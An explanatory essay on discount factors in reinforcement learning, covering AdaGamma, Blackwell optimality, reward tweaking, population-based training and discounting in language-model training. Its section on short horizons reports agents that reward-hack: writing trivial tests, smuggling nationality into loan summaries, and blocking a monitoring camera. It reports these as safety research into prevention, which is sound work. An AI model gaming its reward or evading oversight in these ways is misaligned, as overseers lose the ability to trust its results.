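*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) examines which forms of discounting a rational agent could use. It starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard conditions of expected-utility theory, which let numbers represent preferences between gambles. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that would produce the same behavior. The sixth requires the agent's ranking of future plans to be the same just before and just after it takes an action. The seventh requires changes to the plan after step n to matter less and less as n grows.

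The discount follows from the sixth axiom. The agent's utility before an action and its expected utility after the action must rank all later plans alike. Two utility scales that rank every gamble alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Hence

U(before) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(after)

The shift R is the reward, and the positive factor Γ is the discount. The argument allows Γ to differ between states and to be 1 or greater.

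Pitis gives an example that no constant γ fits. A walker can follow a high, middle or low path along a cliff forever, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying high is worth 50, staying in the middle 0 and staying low 100. He also assigns values to four routes that end on the low path:

| Route | Value |
|---|---|
| Middle, then low | 80 |
| Middle for one extra step, then low | 70 |
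| High, middle, then low | 70 |
| High for one extra step, then middle and low | 60 |

With a constant γ < 1, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, and for a step on the high path 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, so staying in the middle forever must be worth more than staying high forever. This contradicts the assigned values, which are 0 for staying in the middle and 50 for staying high. Discounts of 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.5 for staying high, with suitable rewards, fit all the assigned values.

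Now suppose the walker on the high path slips to the middle half the time, and the discount for trying to stay high is 1.2. If it takes the middle-then-low route after slipping, its utility is

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80) = 182.5

The result is finite because only half of each step's weight returns to the high path, and 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1. If there were no slips, the result would grow without limit.

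Yeh calls the general condition eventual discounting, following work by Stachurski and Zhang. It requires that, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n discounts be below 1 from every state and under every policy. On the slippery cliff, the largest expected product is 1.2 after one step and 1.26 after two, then falls below 1 at the seventh step. Yeh proves that Q-learning and two of its variants converge under this condition when the agent stores its values in a table. Discount factors above 1 are useful to economists because a negative real interest rate implies one.

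These results permit variable discounts but don't show that an agent needs them to behave well. Pitis also proves that for any constant γ below 1, some set of rewards preserves the best policy and its values. However, calculating those rewards requires already knowing these values, and the constant-γ version can still rank suboptimal policies wrongly.

### Why the TD error is a poor teacher

When Wang and colleagues trained γ(s) to reduce held-out TD errors, it fell to its lower limit because it multiplies part of the target used to compute those errors.

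Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth either 50 or 150, with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, a perfect critic values the current state at 99. The targets are 49.5 and 148.5, and the average squared error is about 2,450. If the critic's prediction stays at 99, lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the targets to 45 and 135 and the error to 2,106. The error falls only because the smaller γ brings the two targets closer together.

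The critic then learns the lower average target, 90. The error against this new estimate is smallest at γ = 0.72, so minimizing the error lowers γ further. Only a lower limit on γ or a separate penalty stops the decline.

### Matching a five-step return

In AdaGamma, their own method, Wang and colleagues instead train γ(s) to make a one-step estimate match a longer return. For each stored transition, the network minimizes

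(r₀ + γ(s₀)V(s₁) − G₅)²

where

G₅ = r₀ + γ̄r₁ + γ̄²r₂ + γ̄³r₃ + γ̄⁴r₄ + γ̄⁵V(s₅)

Here γ̄ is a reference discount, the same for all states. The update treats V and G₅ as constants, so lowering γ(s₀) changes the estimate but not its target. If the episode ends early, the return stops there.

For a reward of 1 and a next state worth 50, the γ that makes the two sides equal is (G₅ − 1)/50.

| Five-step return | Matching γ | Effective horizon if constant (steps) |
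|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.94 | 17 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 51 | 1.00, capped at 0.999 | 1,000 |

A 2% change in the return can halve the horizon or multiply it by 20. The network averages over many samples, which removes random variation but not a consistent error.

The limits on γ(s) are usually 0.9 and 0.999, but the table of settings gives 0.97 as the lower limit for SAC on the four-legged robot. Three small penalties pull γ(s) towards a reference value γ̄, discourage differences between states and keep γ(s) away from its limits. γ̄ starts at 0.98. In the SAC experiments, after a warm-up period, it moves a tenth of the way towards the average γ(s) every five episodes.

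To test for collapse, Wang and colleagues trained SAC on the safe-navigation task for 300,000 steps with five seeds and a fixed γ̄. They measured the standard deviation of γ(s) across 2,048 saved states.

| Training loss for γ(s) | Penalties | Spread across states | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | All three | 0.0014 | 26.4 ± 0.2 |
| TD error | None | 0.0000 | 26.1 ± 0.4 |
| Five-step match | All three | 0.0216 | 27.2 ± 0.1 |
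| Five-step match | None | 0.0238 | 27.2 ± 0.2 |

Training on the TD error made γ(s) nearly the same in every state, with an average of 0.911, and without penalties it fell to the lower limit everywhere. With the five-step loss, γ(s) varied about 15 times as much between states, even without penalties, so the loss itself prevented the collapse. Reward differed by only 3%, and some of that difference may come from the higher average γ (0.971 with the five-step loss) rather than from the variation between states.

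### Scores and controls

The main experiments used five seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations, with γ in brackets. The "matched" column shows results for agents whose fixed γ equals the average that AdaGamma learned.

| Agent and task | Fixed γ = 0.99 | Matched fixed γ | Best fixed γ tested | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, humanoid | 5,371 ± 11 | 5,830 ± 7 (0.986) | 6,346 ± 15 (0.98) | 6,908 ± 22 |
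| SAC, four-legged robot | 3,101 ± 748 | 3,462 ± 1,803 (0.9733) | 3,779 ± 645 (0.975) | 4,130 ± 1,155 |
| SAC, navigation reward | 27.8 ± 0.9 | 27.1 ± 4.6 (0.9989) | 28.0 ± 1.1 (0.98) | 28.3 ± 1.1 |
| PPO, humanoid | 412 ± 40 | – | 456 ± 28 (0.995) | 477 ± 51 |
| PPO, four-legged robot | 990 ± 114 | 1,034 ± 192 (0.999) | 1,065 ± 194 (0.998) | 1,172 ± 190 |
| PPO, navigation reward | 22.6 ± 1.3 | 23.9 ± 1.9 (0.9988) | 25.7 ± 1.3 (0.999) | 26.3 ± 0.9 |

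AdaGamma has the highest average in every row. The clearest result is on the humanoid, where SAC with AdaGamma scored 29% more than SAC with γ = 0.99 and 9% more than SAC with the best fixed value. The spreads in this comparison are surprisingly small for separately trained agents, given that SAC with γ = 0.95 varied by 1,826 points on the same task.

On the four-legged robot, SAC's gain of about 1,000 points is 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The lead over the best fixed γ is even smaller.

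In the navigation task, AdaGamma reduced SAC's average safety cost from 52.5 ± 40.8 to 29.4 ± 18.6, still above the limit of 25. This reduction depended on the length of the return used to train γ(s). With returns of 10 and 20 steps, the costs were 56.2 and 57.7, slightly higher than with a fixed γ.

The method also raised average scores with two other algorithms, DDPG and TRPO, on both robots. With DDPG on the humanoid, it scored 457, almost the same as the critic-disagreement rule's 454. On Acrobot, a small swing-up task, it lowered PPO's score from −95 to −115.

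Wang and colleagues conclude from the matched runs that the improvement comes from state-dependent discounting, not from a better overall γ. The runs don't fully rule out a better overall γ, however. For PPO on the humanoid, AdaGamma's γ averaged 0.9846, but the fixed values tested "around the learned mean" were all higher, at 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9999. The matched agents also kept one γ throughout training, whereas AdaGamma's could change as it learned. A better control would use AdaGamma's average γ at each point in training for every state.

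For PPO on the four-legged robot, the reported average γ was 0.9990, equal to the upper limit to four decimal places. γ must have been at that limit in almost every state, yet AdaGamma still scored 138 points more than a fixed γ of 0.999. Differences between states can hardly explain that gap, so it must come mainly from chance or from changes in γ earlier in training.

For SAC in the navigation task, the average discount factor was 0.9989. Discount factors between 0.9 and 0.999 with that average can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.004, much smaller than the 0.022 in the collapse test, where γ̄ did not adapt. A small spread can still matter this close to 1, since 0.995 and 0.999 correspond to horizons of 200 and 1,000 steps, but it is weak evidence that varying the discount factor between states lowered the safety cost.

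### A trial with a million users

Wang and colleagues also tested AdaGamma in a live system at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. The system chooses which discount coupons to offer customers. Its reward combines growth in orders with a penalty for unusually deep discounts.

They randomly divided about a million users between SAC with AdaGamma and ordinary SAC, balancing the groups on order history and coupon use. Over four weeks, orders from recommendations grew consistently more in the AdaGamma group. Coupon spending as a share of sales differed by less than 0.1% between the groups, so larger subsidies do not explain the result. Wang and colleagues report that the gain was statistically significant but do not state its size in the text.

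The trial is good evidence that one recommendation policy outperformed another, but weaker evidence about adaptive discounting in general. Although a large number of users makes the comparison between two policies precise, it doesn't show how much policies trained by the same method vary. The trial also had no group whose agent used a different fixed γ.

### What the convergence theory covers

The proofs for AdaGamma assume a finite table of values, exact updates and a fixed γ(s) below 1. Then repeated backups converge to a single set of values, and alternating between evaluating and improving the policy reaches the best policy for that γ(s). Small changes in γ(s) also cause bounded changes in value, which gives the tracking bound for a changing discount.

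The theory does not cover neural networks, sampling errors, the adaptive reference or the joint learning of γ(s), the critic and the policy. The PPO version has no corresponding proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not claim that variable discounting is always better than constant discounting. Convergence also does not show that the chosen γ(s) leads to more undiscounted reward, because the agent could converge to the best policy for a poor objective, as the taxi did.

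### Where the differences between states come from

*The derivation and proposed tests in this part are the author's own, not Wang and colleagues'.*

Wang and colleagues interpret a high γ(s) as a sign that information about the future is reliable. The loss supports a different interpretation. Suppose that the critic is exact for the constant discount γ̄, and that the stored actions come from the current policy. Once the agent has reached s₁, the rewards and final estimate that follow have an average discounted value of V(s₁). The five-step return is therefore

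G₅ = r₀ + γ̄V(s₁) + e

where e is random error with an average of zero, whatever s₁ is. Substituting this into the loss and taking the average gives

average loss = average of (γ(s₀) − γ̄)² · V(s₁)² + average of e²

The error term does not depend on γ(s₀), and the remaining term is smallest when γ(s₀) = γ̄. The same is true in every state, unless all the possible next states have a value of zero. Noisy rewards increase the loss but do not change the best γ. Unreliable transitions do not change it either, because the estimate and the five-step return both follow the same transition to s₁. With an exact critic and matching data, the method would learn a constant discount factor.

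Differences between states must therefore come from some mismatch, apart from the network's own fitting errors and the penalties. Let b be the average amount by which the return over the next four steps, including the final estimate, exceeds V(s₁). If only one next state is possible, the loss is smallest at

γ(s₀) = γ̄ · (1 + b / V(s₁))

The learned discount compensates for the critic's error. With γ̄ = 0.98 and V(s₁) = 50, a critic that is 1 too low by this measure gives a γ of 0.9996, which is above the upper limit, and a critic that is 1 too high gives 0.960.

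This mismatch can arise in at least three ways:

- **Critic error.** The critic may be wrong by different amounts in different states, especially while the agent is still improving.
- **Old data.** SAC learns from stored actions of earlier policies. If those actions were worse than the current ones, the five-step return is too low and γ(s) falls.
- **Different targets.** SAC's value estimates include a bonus for random actions, but the rewards inside G₅, as Wang and colleagues write it, do not. The missing bonus shifts γ(s) by an amount that depends on the state. The critic also trains with γ(s), while G₅ uses γ̄.

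The adaptive reference γ̄ can magnify a small, consistent mismatch. If the average γ(s) were always 0.001 above γ̄, each update would raise γ̄ by 0.0001. With episodes of 1,000 steps, γ̄ would climb from 0.98 to about 0.998 during a million-step run. This could explain why several averages ended near a limit, but Wang and colleagues do not report how γ̄ changed during training, which would be needed to confirm it.

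AdaGamma may still be useful if it mainly corrects the critic. Substituting the formula for γ(s₀) into the one-step target turns that target into the average five-step target. The method could therefore give the critic some of the benefit of longer returns. Using five-step targets with a fixed γ could provide the same benefit more simply.

A small task with known transitions would help separate these explanations. Researchers could compute the exact values for γ̄, supply them to the γ network and collect fresh data from the current policy, with matching bonuses and no adaptive reference. According to the derivation, γ(s) should then be the same in every state. They could next introduce a learned critic, old data and mismatched bonuses one at a time to see which makes γ(s) vary between states again. To test the reliability interpretation, they could add zero-mean reward noise in half the states.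 If the derivation is right, γ(s) should still be the same in every state.

Two further controls on the robots would show whether the differences in γ between states help. One is SAC with five-step targets and no learned γ. The other keeps AdaGamma's values of γ(s) but shuffles them among the states. If shuffling leaves the score unchanged, the agent is not benefiting from which state gets which γ.

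## Whether the agent's real horizon follows its discount factor

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), describes how the learning update weighs rewards. The trained agent's real horizon also depends on the task, the critic, the policy update, the reward and any outer loop. So an agent can learn to give up reward now for more later even with γ = 0, or to ignore everything after the next step even with γ = 1.

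### When a higher γ changes nothing

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every task with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Raising γ beyond this threshold still changes the values, but the longer horizon does not improve a perfect planner's policy.

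The threshold exists because the value of a state under a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is zero at only finitely many values of γ, unless the policies have equal value at every γ. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a last crossing point below 1, after which the optimal policies stay the same. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

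In the hazard fork described earlier, the best choice changes at γ values of about 0.28 and 0.72. Above 0.72 it stays the same, so perfect planners with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9999 both go left, although their effective horizons are 5 and 10,000 steps.

Designers rarely know a task well enough to compute its threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the threshold for any finite task whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers, based on how close together the roots of a polynomial can be. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends the idea to two-player games. If γ is high enough for every one-player problem that results from fixing one player's strategy, it is high enough for the game. These results concern perfect planners, but a learning agent can get worse when γ is raised above the threshold.

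### How far observed rewards reach

In the advantage formula of Schulman and colleagues, each TD error counts γλ times as much as the one before it. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the product is 0.9405, which gives a horizon of about 17 steps instead of the 100 that γ alone would give.

Suppose a reward of 1 arrives 50 steps after an action, while the critic still estimates zero for every state. The reward raises the action's estimated advantage by only 0.047, although its discounted value is 0.61. The rest of the credit has to come through the critic, which first learns higher values for the states just before the reward and then for earlier states. Once the critic is accurate, the average advantage is correct for γ = 0.99 whatever λ is. The 17 steps therefore limit how quickly the agent learns about distant rewards but don't change its objective.

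Raising γ alone barely extends the horizon for observed rewards. At γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, but the horizon for observed rewards is still just under 20. An adaptive method that raises γ without raising λ relies on the critic for nearly all of the added horizon, and critics are least reliable when γ is high.

### What the policy update leaves out

The exact gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode multiplies the policy update at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, the last decision in a 1,000-step episode would have a weight of about 0.00004, so the agent would learn almost nothing from it. Most software leaves out this factor and weights all steps equally. The agent then uses a new 100-step horizon at every step, which maximizes neither the discounted return from the start nor the undiscounted total.

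Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that this common update is not the gradient of any function. They also built an example in which it leads to the worst possible policy by both discounted and undiscounted measures.

Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, offer a reason why it usually works anyway. In a task that ends, the expected undiscounted total equals the expected value of

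V(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [V(s₁) + V(s₂) + V(s₃) + …]

where each V is a value at the lower discount γ. A policy can improve this total by raising the values of the states it visits or by visiting states with higher values. The common update accounts for the change in values but ignores the change in which states the agent visits, so it follows only part of the true gradient.

In the hazard fork with γ = 0.5, the values along the right branch are 12.5, 25 and −50, and the formula gives the correct total, 12.5 + 0.5 × (25 − 50) = 0. The common update omits the later values at the fork and compares only 12.5 with the left branch's 10, so it favors going right. Leaving out γ^t makes late decisions count as much as early ones, but it does not lengthen the horizon of any single decision.

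Tang and colleagues propose a correction that treats the short-horizon values of later states as extra rewards. Repeating the correction brings the estimate closer to the value at a higher γ, but each repetition cuts the error bound by only 10% when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999. In their tests on simulated robots, PPO generally scored lower when trained with γ = 0.999 than with 0.99. One round of the correction, mixed in with a weight of 0.01, generally raised scores, but the gain depended on tuning that weight carefully.

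### Putting the long run into the reward

A designer can also keep γ low and change the reward. In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) start by observing that dividing each reward by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the start of the episode, exactly cancels the discounting. At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the reward at t = 50 by about 194.

Tessler and Mannor's practical method instead learns a substitute reward. It trains a network on pairs of segments from past episodes so that the segment with the larger total of real rewards also has the larger discounted sum of substitute rewards. The agent trains only on the substitute rewards. They tested the method with TD3 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and scored the agents by their undiscounted total reward over 1,000 steps.

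| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Original reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 ± 63 | 801 ± 510 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 ± 66 | 970 ± 253 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 ± 6 | 2,266 ± 730 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,996 ± 617 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,405 ± 141 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,161 ± 73 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1,474 ± 608 | 1,331 ± 31 |

Agents with a 50-step horizon scored nearly as well with the substitute reward as the best agents did with the original reward. The scores average the best policy from each of five seeds, and the large spreads at low γ mean that some runs gained little. At γ = 1, agents did badly with either reward, although a perfect planner would do best there.

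At γ = 0, the method cannot always rank routes correctly. Suppose two routes share their first step and then end in a reward of 2 or −1, while a third route gives 1 immediately. The third route should rank between the other two, but an agent with γ = 0 counts only the reward from the first step, so it must value those two equally. Tessler and Mannor prove that a suitable reward can still make the best policy optimal at γ = 0, if that reward already includes the value of what comes later.

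### Far-sighted agents with γ = 0

An outer loop can lengthen an agent's horizon without changing γ or the reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a small test for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
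|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. Constant defection earns −0.5 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. A perfect planner cooperates only if γ is above 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should always defect.

Each agent had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. When trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and γ = 0, the agents learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Every T steps, it replaced the lowest-scoring 20% of the agents with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, including their learned parameters, and randomly changed the learning rates. An agent's score was its reward on the last of those T steps. With large populations and small T, the agents often cooperated more than they defected.

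This happened even when T was 1, so the outer loop's horizon was no longer than the agents'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection exploits a correlation. An agent that usually cooperates has probably just cooperated, so it tends to earn about 0, while a habitual defector earns about −0.5. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, even though the cooperator would have earned 0.5 more on that step by defecting.

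Two control experiments support this account. When an outer loop without selection maximized the agents' total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only for T above 1, which shows that a longer outer horizon is also sufficient to produce cooperation. Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Its data contained the same correlation between successive moves, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting.

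The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs as many copies of the environment as there are agents and moves every agent to a different copy at each step. An agent that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever agent replaces it, so cooperating no longer raises its own score relative to the others. In most settings, cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, but it still reached 20% with ten agents and an interval of one step.

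Context swapping did not work well in a more complex simulation of news recommendation, where each recommendation changed what users liked and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This faster change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate.

Krueger and colleagues tuned the learning rate, not γ, but their result also applies to methods that select among agents with different discount factors. Elfwing and colleagues likewise copied whole networks and ranked agents by total points. Selection could therefore have favored far-sighted behavior directly, so their final γ values may not show how far ahead the winning agents acted.

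A meta-gradient has less direct control because it changes γ, while the inner loop updates the parameters. It can still raise γ when looking further ahead improves the outer score, though its own short-horizon bias limits this. Keeping an agent short-sighted therefore requires restricting the outer loop as well as the starting γ.

### Short horizons on purpose

Most work on adaptive discounting treats a short horizon as a drawback to be accepted for stable learning. Some safety researchers instead want a short horizon to limit reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that current AI agents often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work. A long horizon allows hacks that need preparation, which can be harder to notice because each step may look harmless.

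In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval reward, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0 and adding the overseer's foresight to the reward. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Two of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in tasks with two steps:

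- **Writing code.** The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, and the reward for the solution depended on how many of those tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Judging loans.** The model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly in this artificial data. The ordinary agent learned to hide clues to it in the summary, and its decisions got much worse when the researchers switched the nationality. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without that information, and switching the nationality had no effect.

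The third experiment varied the horizon directly. On a small grid, an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box. When approval was accurate, agents that optimized one step ahead pushed in a single box, as intended, while those with long horizons blocked the camera.

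As the researchers added more noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. David Lindner, who worked on MONA, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behavior. The upper limit depended on how many steps separated blocking the camera from the extra reward.

For horizons longer than one step, MONA cuts off later rewards instead of discounting them. With discounting at γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.5% of its weight, so a large enough reward can justify preparing a hack. With a cutoff, the objective for the current action excludes rewards past the horizon, but they can still influence that action indirectly by changing how the agent learns to act in later steps. In the neural-network version of the grid experiment, γ was 1, and the short horizon came entirely from cutting the agent's experience into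 short segments.

The approval also must not depend on what actually happens later. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the hack returned. As in Tessler and Mannor's method, a reward that reflects later outcomes gives an agent a long horizon even when γ is 0.

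*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal approval in the grid task with a learned one. In the original data, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA led to no hacking and to the intended behavior in 99.9% of cases. Heath's best agent with learned approval never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

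The case for longer horizons is strongest when designers trust the reward. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They accept this drawback only for future systems whose strategies people cannot check. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because the risks are still limited. Lindner suggests letting an agent act for as long as possible before anyone judges its work, provided it cannot cause catastrophic harm in that time.

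A short horizon does not prevent hacks that take only one step. Hard-coding the answers to a test can take only one step, so MONA would not prevent some of the cheating MIRI describes. A longer horizon does not always make an agent more capable, since feedback over a medium range can be more misleading than immediate feedback.

### Whether choices stay consistent

An agent is consistent over time if it carries out the plan it preferred at the start unless it learns something new. Suppose it can take a reward of 10 in 5 steps or wait for 15 in 7 steps. The table compares the values of the two rewards at the start and after 5 steps, with the smaller reward first.

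| Discounting | At the start | After 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant γ = 0.9 | 5.90 or 7.17 | 10 or 12.15 |
| γ(s) = 0.5 in one early state, 0.9 elsewhere | 3.28 or 3.99 | 10 or 12.15 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | 1.67 or 1.88 | 10 or 5 |

With a constant γ, the agent plans to wait for the larger reward and does. An agent with a fixed γ(s) is also consistent, because the low discount factor in the early state shrinks both rewards equally. The hyperbolic agent plans to wait but switches to the smaller reward when it is near. An agent that acts on a fixed mixture of several discount factors, like the one used by Fedus and colleagues, can reverse its choices in the same way.

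The reversal disappears if the agent treats hyperbolic discounting as uncertainty about danger and updates its beliefs. Surviving the first 5 steps is evidence that the environment is fairly safe. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a reward 2 steps later rises from 1/3 to 3/4, so the larger reward is worth 11.25 and the agent still waits for it.

Changing γ during training can also cause reversals, even if γ is always the same across states. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 just before the agent reaches the smaller reward, waiting is worth only 9.6, so the agent takes the 10. These reversals happen because the objective changes, and they stop once γ stops changing. Keeping γ fixed within each episode avoids reversals in the middle of a plan.

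### Measuring the horizon by behavior

One way to measure an agent's horizon is to offer it choices between small early rewards and larger late ones. Suppose it gives up a reward of 1 now for a reward of 2 that is 10 steps away, but not for one that is 11 steps away. Its choices imply a γ between 0.933 and 0.939, which corresponds to a horizon of about 15 or 16 steps. Repeating the test with other delays would show whether one γ fits them all. With hyperbolic discounting, the implied γ would rise with the delay.

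The prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues can serve the same purpose. If cooperating lowers the current reward by c and raises the next one by 1, a perfect planner cooperates when γ is above c. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore tests for a much longer horizon. If an agent trained with γ below c still cooperates, that suggests its foresight comes from something other than the discount factor.

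Such tests have to separate short-sightedness from ignorance. An agent that has never found the later reward will ignore it at any γ, so the experimenter should first check that the agent knows the reward is there. Ordinary tasks are less informative than choices designed for the test, because many values of γ may lead to the same policy in an ordinary task. With an agent trained by MONA, far-sighted behavior may come entirely from the approval. To check, researchers could change a later outcome, keep the approval the same and train the agent again. If its early actions change, it is responding to the outcome itself.

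*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a property of the task rather than the agent. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must search ahead to find the best action if it evaluates the positions it reaches by playing randomly from there. In the hazard fork, no choices remain after the first one, so random play gives the correct totals of 0 for the right branch and 10 for the left. One step of search is therefore enough, although a discounting agent needs a γ above 0.72 to prefer left. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their measure predicted the performance of PPO and DQN better than earlier theoretical bounds did. It can help explain why a task is easy or hard to learn, but it doesn't show how far ahead a trained agent looks.

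## Discounting in the training of language models

Most developers who train language models by reinforcement learning set γ to 1. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The reward usually comes once, at the end, from a program that checks the answer or a second model that rates it.

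The return is therefore finite without discounting. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) consider γ = 1 safe for this reason and set γ = 0 only where the text ends. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1.

### A penalty on length

When the only reward comes at the end, a lower γ mainly penalizes length. The table shows how much of the final reward is left at the start of a correct answer.

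| γ | 200 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.999 | 81.9% | 13.5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9999 | 98.0% | 81.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a model can answer in 500 tokens and be right 60% of the time, or in 2,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. At γ = 0.9999, the long answer has an expected discounted value of 0.74 and the short one 0.57. At γ = 0.999, the long answer has a value of 0.12 and the short one 0.36, so training favors the less accurate answer. The two values are equal at a γ of about 0.9997.

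Discounting penalizes length only in correct answers if wrong ones earn 0. If wrong answers earn −1, discounting encourages the model to make them longer, because a negative reward counts for less when it comes later.

### Shorter answers at similar accuracy

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use this penalty deliberately. Their models write their reasoning between special tags before giving an answer. The total reward is

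R = γ^K · (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. The final answer and the formatting don't count towards K. When the researchers discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

Their theoretical argument uses Blackwell optimality, which means being optimal for every γ close enough to 1. If a policy is right with probability p and its correct answers take L steps on average, its expected discounted reward for γ near 1 is approximately

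p · [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term vanishes, so a Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest possible accuracy. Among equally accurate policies, the length term favors the one with the shortest responses. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a suitable γ below 1 exists for any finite set of policies and questions.

That γ may be extremely close to 1. If raising accuracy from 90% to 91% takes 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, only a γ above about 0.999997 favors the more accurate policy. Ayoub and colleagues find a practical value by lowering γ until training accuracy starts to fall below that of the undiscounted model.

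They trained four models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is used as the advantage for every token in the answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
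|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
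| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed level or rose. Some of the accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems per run. The researchers also gave discounted models more attempts per question where needed, so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens.

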